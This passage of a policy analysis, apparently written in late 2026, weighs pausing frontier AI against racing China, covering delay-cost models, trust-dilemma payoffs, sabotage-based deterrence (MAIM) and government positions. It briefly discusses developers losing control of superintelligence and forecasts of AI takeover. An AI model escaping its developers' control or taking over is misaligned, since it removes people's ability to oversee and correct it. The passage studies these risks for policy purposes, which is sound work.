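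A secret project could defeat such a plan, and better algorithms would make a secret project easier by reducing the compute it needs. Suppose inspectors can find any data centre with more than a thousandth of the compute now needed for a superhuman AI researcher. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a data centre just under that limit will be large enough after about four years. If the plan slows algorithmic progress to twofold a year, it will take about ten years. A plan that aims to hold until 2040 therefore has to restrict research as well as chips.

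### The costs of delay

Delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 62 million people die each year, or 170,000 a day. If an aligned superintelligence would quickly end most disease and ageing, then for each day it is delayed, many people could die whom it would have saved.

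Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. If people have about 40 years left on average, but would live 1,400 years with the medicine a superintelligence could provide, then building it increases their expected lifespan unless the risk that it kills them exceeds 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

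That calculation compares superintelligence now with never building it. The choice between now and later depends on how fast the risk is falling. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. On a simple version of Bostrom's reasoning, another year's delay helps people alive today if conditional risk falls over that year by more than 0.75 per cent of the chance that superintelligence goes well. At a conditional risk of 30 per cent, that threshold is about 0.5 percentage points a year. Waiting is therefore worthwhile even for them if safety work lowers the risk by one point a year, but if the risk isn't falling, waiting leads to more deaths without making superintelligence any safer. The threshold would be lower if cures took years to test and distribute, or if existing AI could provide many of them.

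People who also count future generations should accept far longer delays. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because so many people could live later. Much of the dispute about pausing is therefore about whose lives count, which forecasts cannot settle.

The economist Charles Jones models the benefits as economic growth in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his main example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Society should stop using it when another year's growth is no longer worth the danger:

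v(c) = g/δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. With these numbers, society should stop when v reaches 10, and Jones sets its starting value at 6. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, v takes 40 years to reach 10, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer (a risk-aversion parameter of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after four and a half years, having run a risk of about 4 per cent.

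People would accept more extinction risk if AI also lengthened their lives, because they would be risking life to gain life. Suppose they discount the future by 1 per cent a year and AI halves a yearly death rate of 1 per cent. Their discounted life expectancy rises from 50 years to 67, so they would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 25 per cent even without any gain in consumption. In Jones's basic model, AI's danger is a state risk, which lasts for as long as people use AI. The model leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, so it can't be used to judge whether a pause for safety research would be worthwhile.

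A company or country that slows down while its rivals don't may lose its influence over how superintelligence is built and still not postpone it. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than accepting a moderate existential risk. The risk of a permanent pause is a stronger reason against an indefinite ban than against a delay of a year or two.

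In his 2026 analysis, Bostrom often favours moving quickly until AGI is possible, then pausing briefly before full deployment. Researchers could then test the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like, and would probably learn more from each month of delay than they would earlier. But the leading company would have to stop when continuing was most valuable to it. The pause is more likely to hold if companies have agreed on its conditions and let outsiders inspect their chips well before then.

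## Checking the step from a short forecast to a national race

Some people who expect superintelligence within a few years conclude that their country must build it first. That conclusion needs four premises besides the forecast:

1. A small lead gives a country decisive power over its rivals.
2. The rival is racing to build superintelligence, or soon will be.
3. The leading country can control what it builds.
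4. It can stop the rival from stealing it.

The value of a small lead depends on the speed of takeoff. Suppose the United States automates AI research six months before China does, and its research then goes ten times as fast. By the time China automates its own research, the United States has made five years of progress at the old pace. If research only doubles in speed, it has made one year. Either way, the United States has about six months to make its lead permanent. Five years of progress might be enough for that, but one probably wouldn't be. Evidence of a fast takeoff therefore makes a small lead look more valuable. It also makes developers less likely to keep control of their AI systems, because they would have less time to find and correct faults.

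### Three proposals

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks no startup can handle superintelligence. He states outright that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage. His claim that China isn't "at all out of the game yet" is weaker, because a country may be able to race but not try to. He thinks control is solvable but easy to get wrong in a fast takeoff. He also thinks the premise about theft is false today, because AI companies are handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". His premises therefore support securing the companies before speeding them up, since a faster programme with poor security would speed up China too.

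In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. MeriTalk reports that this was the top recommendation of 32, and that the commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a small lead in AGI may not be decisive, because a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, calls the commission's evidence for a race "threadbare". Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, which helps to explain the recommendation but isn't evidence for its premises.

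In January 2025, Dario Amodei argued for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He thought a lead could last because AI can help make smarter AI, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*). Export controls require less of the leader than a crash programme does. They lengthen the lead by slowing the rival, and the leader can spend the extra time on safety.

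But having more chips doesn't by itself give a country a long lead. If China had a fifth of America's training compute and equally good algorithms, and those algorithms improved sixfold a year, China would reach America's present level in about 11 months, even if it bought no more chips.

Amodei still gives China as a reason not to stop. Lifland quotes a November 2026 passage in which Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, so he accepts that his conclusion depends on AI being controllable.

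### Is China racing, and could it steal the lead?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Chan (2026) describes their strategy as putting AI to use, with efforts at every level from chips to applications. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's different emphasis partly to government policy and partly to constraints on the industry. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China, including one to integrate AI into the economy. A country could reach AGI first and still lose some of the other races.

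This is fairly good evidence that the Chinese government hasn't made superintelligence its goal. It is weaker evidence about Chinese companies, which may be more ambitious, and about what the government will do if automated research starts to look imminent. A large American project could itself lead China to race, in which case the premise would have become true because the United States acted on it.

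Some people who told Washington that a race was under way stood to gain from one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won lucrative contracts. Their interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false. Officials can also come to take the race for granted. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, found that a January 2026 directive refers to "the AI arms race" in a passage about system architecture, without arguing that there is one.

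The premise about theft currently looks weak. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that in July a cybersecurity startup broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. Getting into a company's systems is easier than copying a model's weights, so the incident doesn't show that China could steal a model, though a state's hackers would have far more time and money than a startup.

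But a theft might not close the gap for long. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a shortage of chips could keep China behind even if it had the same models. If China stole an automated researcher but had a fifth of America's chips, and the speed of research were proportional to compute, China would make one year of progress in the time the United States made five. It would have to keep stealing newer models to stay level.

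### How a race could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that the same assumptions imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the American project before it succeeded. China might judge that the United States would not start a nuclear war over a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. Good American security makes this danger worse, because if China can't steal the research, sabotage or war may look like its only options. If China can steal it, China can keep up and has less reason to attack, but the United States gains no lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely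 to turn into a war.

A lead is decisive only if capabilities improve very quickly, and that is when developers are most likely to lose control. A system that could defeat the world's armies would also threaten the country that built it. Even if the system obeyed its operators, those few people could use it against their own government. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that winning such a race would protect democracy, the usual reason for wanting the United States to win.

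They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. The table shows one country's payoffs, using their illustrative numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

(Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which contradicts their explanation.)

If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Even inspections that are far from perfect could make each side that confident that the other is holding back.

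The result depends on the low value assigned to winning alone. If that payoff is 9 instead of 2, each country needs to be at least 50 per cent confident that the other is holding back to justify holding back itself. If the payoff is above 10, racing is better whatever the rival does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks the United States would probably control its superintelligence and remain a democracy might well choose a number above 10. People who disagree about racing therefore disagree largely about whether a country could control its superintelligence.

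Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which building superintelligence is rational. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence. The United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, so going ahead is the smaller risk. But holding back would be safer if an agreement with inspections cut the chance of China going ahead to 5 per cent, or if, without any agreement, the chance of losing control were 30 per cent.

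*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The practical difficulty is checking compliance. Katzke and Futerman expected inspectors to recognise a superintelligence project by its enormous data centres, but warned that better algorithms could change this. That now looks like a serious problem, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed much less training compute than the old trend implied. Companies also use the same kinds of data centre for their most advanced research and for serving customers.

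### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an alternative to racing in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect countries to sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving one country control of superintelligence, and they want to turn that threat into a stable system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A country would begin with spying and cyberattacks, and could attack data centres or power stations if the rival continued. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that the main red line is fully autonomous AI research.

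MAIM would stop the project before it succeeded, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it would hold for some years, until countries could rely on inspections instead.

Delaney divides the prediction that this will happen, with the United States in the lead, into three claims. The probability of each claim assumes that the earlier claims are true.

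| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Together these give about 25 per cent. On this estimate, sabotage is a serious possibility, but no government should count on it to stop a rival.

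One objection is that countries can't see how close their rivals are to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than supporters of MAIM admit. METR's work at Anthropic supports this, because even with the company's cooperation METR couldn't measure its pace of progress precisely. Spies might see documents that Anthropic withheld from METR, but they would be just as unsure what the documents meant.

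The red line is also unclear. Anthropic estimates that Claude led a growing share of its research over several months in 2026. No day in that period was an obvious moment for a rival to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where that threshold lies. This is a reasonable answer about threats in general, but a destructive cyberattack is much easier to notice than a gradual change in how a company does research.

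David Abecassis of MIRI objects that the step from automated research to superintelligence might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years. The takeoff models mostly support that answer, but if takeoff were slow enough, rivals could keep up and would have no reason for sabotage.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their point that a country that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so a threatened country may carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still make the country spend money on protection and might push it towards less dangerous methods. This reply supports MAIM as a way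 to slow a race, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also presents it as no more than that.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if companies become very hard to hack, the only deterrent left will be the threat of missile strikes. Delaney notes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should want remote data centres and security short of the highest level, so that rivals can watch and disrupt projects without killing many people. A government that follows this advice can't also make its models impossible to steal.

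Researchers at RAND have proposed ways to make a small lead matter less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. If a country could withstand whatever a rival did with a temporary lead, neither side would have much reason to race or attack. Nobody knows whether a country could become resilient enough to withstand a superintelligence, so this approach is more promising if takeoff is slow.

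### The same forecast, the opposite policy

The AI Futures Project expects automated AI research about as soon as Aschenbrenner did, but wants the United States to stop. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. One of their reasons was the risk of Chinese theft, whereas others cite rivalry with China as a reason to speed up.

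In December Lifland added that an early pause would show China that the United States was serious about negotiating. He thinks research should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race. Even then, he thinks the United States should go as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety work will take. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. If the United States is nine months ahead and needs six months to make superintelligence safe, it can do that work and still finish first. If it needs five years, the lead is far too short, and safety requires an agreement with China. Lifland thinks the work will take many years. Evidence about alignment would help settle this disagreement, but a better forecast of when superintelligence will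 arrive would not.

Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Like the AI Futures Project, he sees an earlier date as a reason to slow down, because he doubts that anyone could control the result.

### Government positions in December 2026

President Donald Trump called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax" in September, according to the Associated Press. In October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. Reuters reported in November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. These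 statements show that he accepts the premise of a race, but a task force is much less than the crash programme the commission wanted.

Britain favours cooperation. In a speech published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, which Britain will promote when it leads the G20 in 2027. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, companies could automate AI research before the negotiations finish.

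China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps. Two weeks earlier, *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) had predicted that China's most powerful models would not remain free to download. The draft shows that the Chinese government considers the technology valuable enough to protect. It is weak evidence of a race to superintelligence, because a government might adopt the same controls to help its own industry or, as the commerce ministry says, to prevent misuse.

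### If the forecast is ten years too early

Kannegieter argued in 2024 that a ten-year delay in superintelligence would change what governments should do. They would no longer have reason for desperate measures, such as nationalising AI companies or keeping out foreign researchers, and they would have a decade to improve safety and build trust with other countries. Many of his technical doubts about AI are out of date, but this argument doesn't depend on them. The table applies the argument to the main proposals, assuming superintelligence arrives in 2038 instead of 2028.

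| Proposal | Effect of a ten-year error |
|---|---|
| Crash government project | The case for starting now fails. Today's chips would be obsolete by 2038, and rivals would have had ten years to respond. |
| Chip export controls | Much weaker, because China would have ten more years to build its own chip industry. |
| Protection against theft | Still needed, but companies could introduce it more gradually. |
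| Threats of sabotage | The case for attacking today's data centres fails. Talks about red lines would still be useful. |
| Immediate pause | Weaker, because people would bear the costs now and support might run out before the dangerous period. |
| Research on alignment and inspection methods | Still worthwhile, with more time to produce results. |

An unnecessary race is harder to undo than an unnecessary pause once a rival has started its own project in response. Governments can lift a pause, although they would have lost some of AI's benefits and perhaps some of their lead. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer. Research on inspection methods avoids both problems better than most proposals, because governments could use whatever methods exist in 2027 and better ones later. Delaney considers this research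 worthwhile whether or not one wants countries to threaten sabotage.
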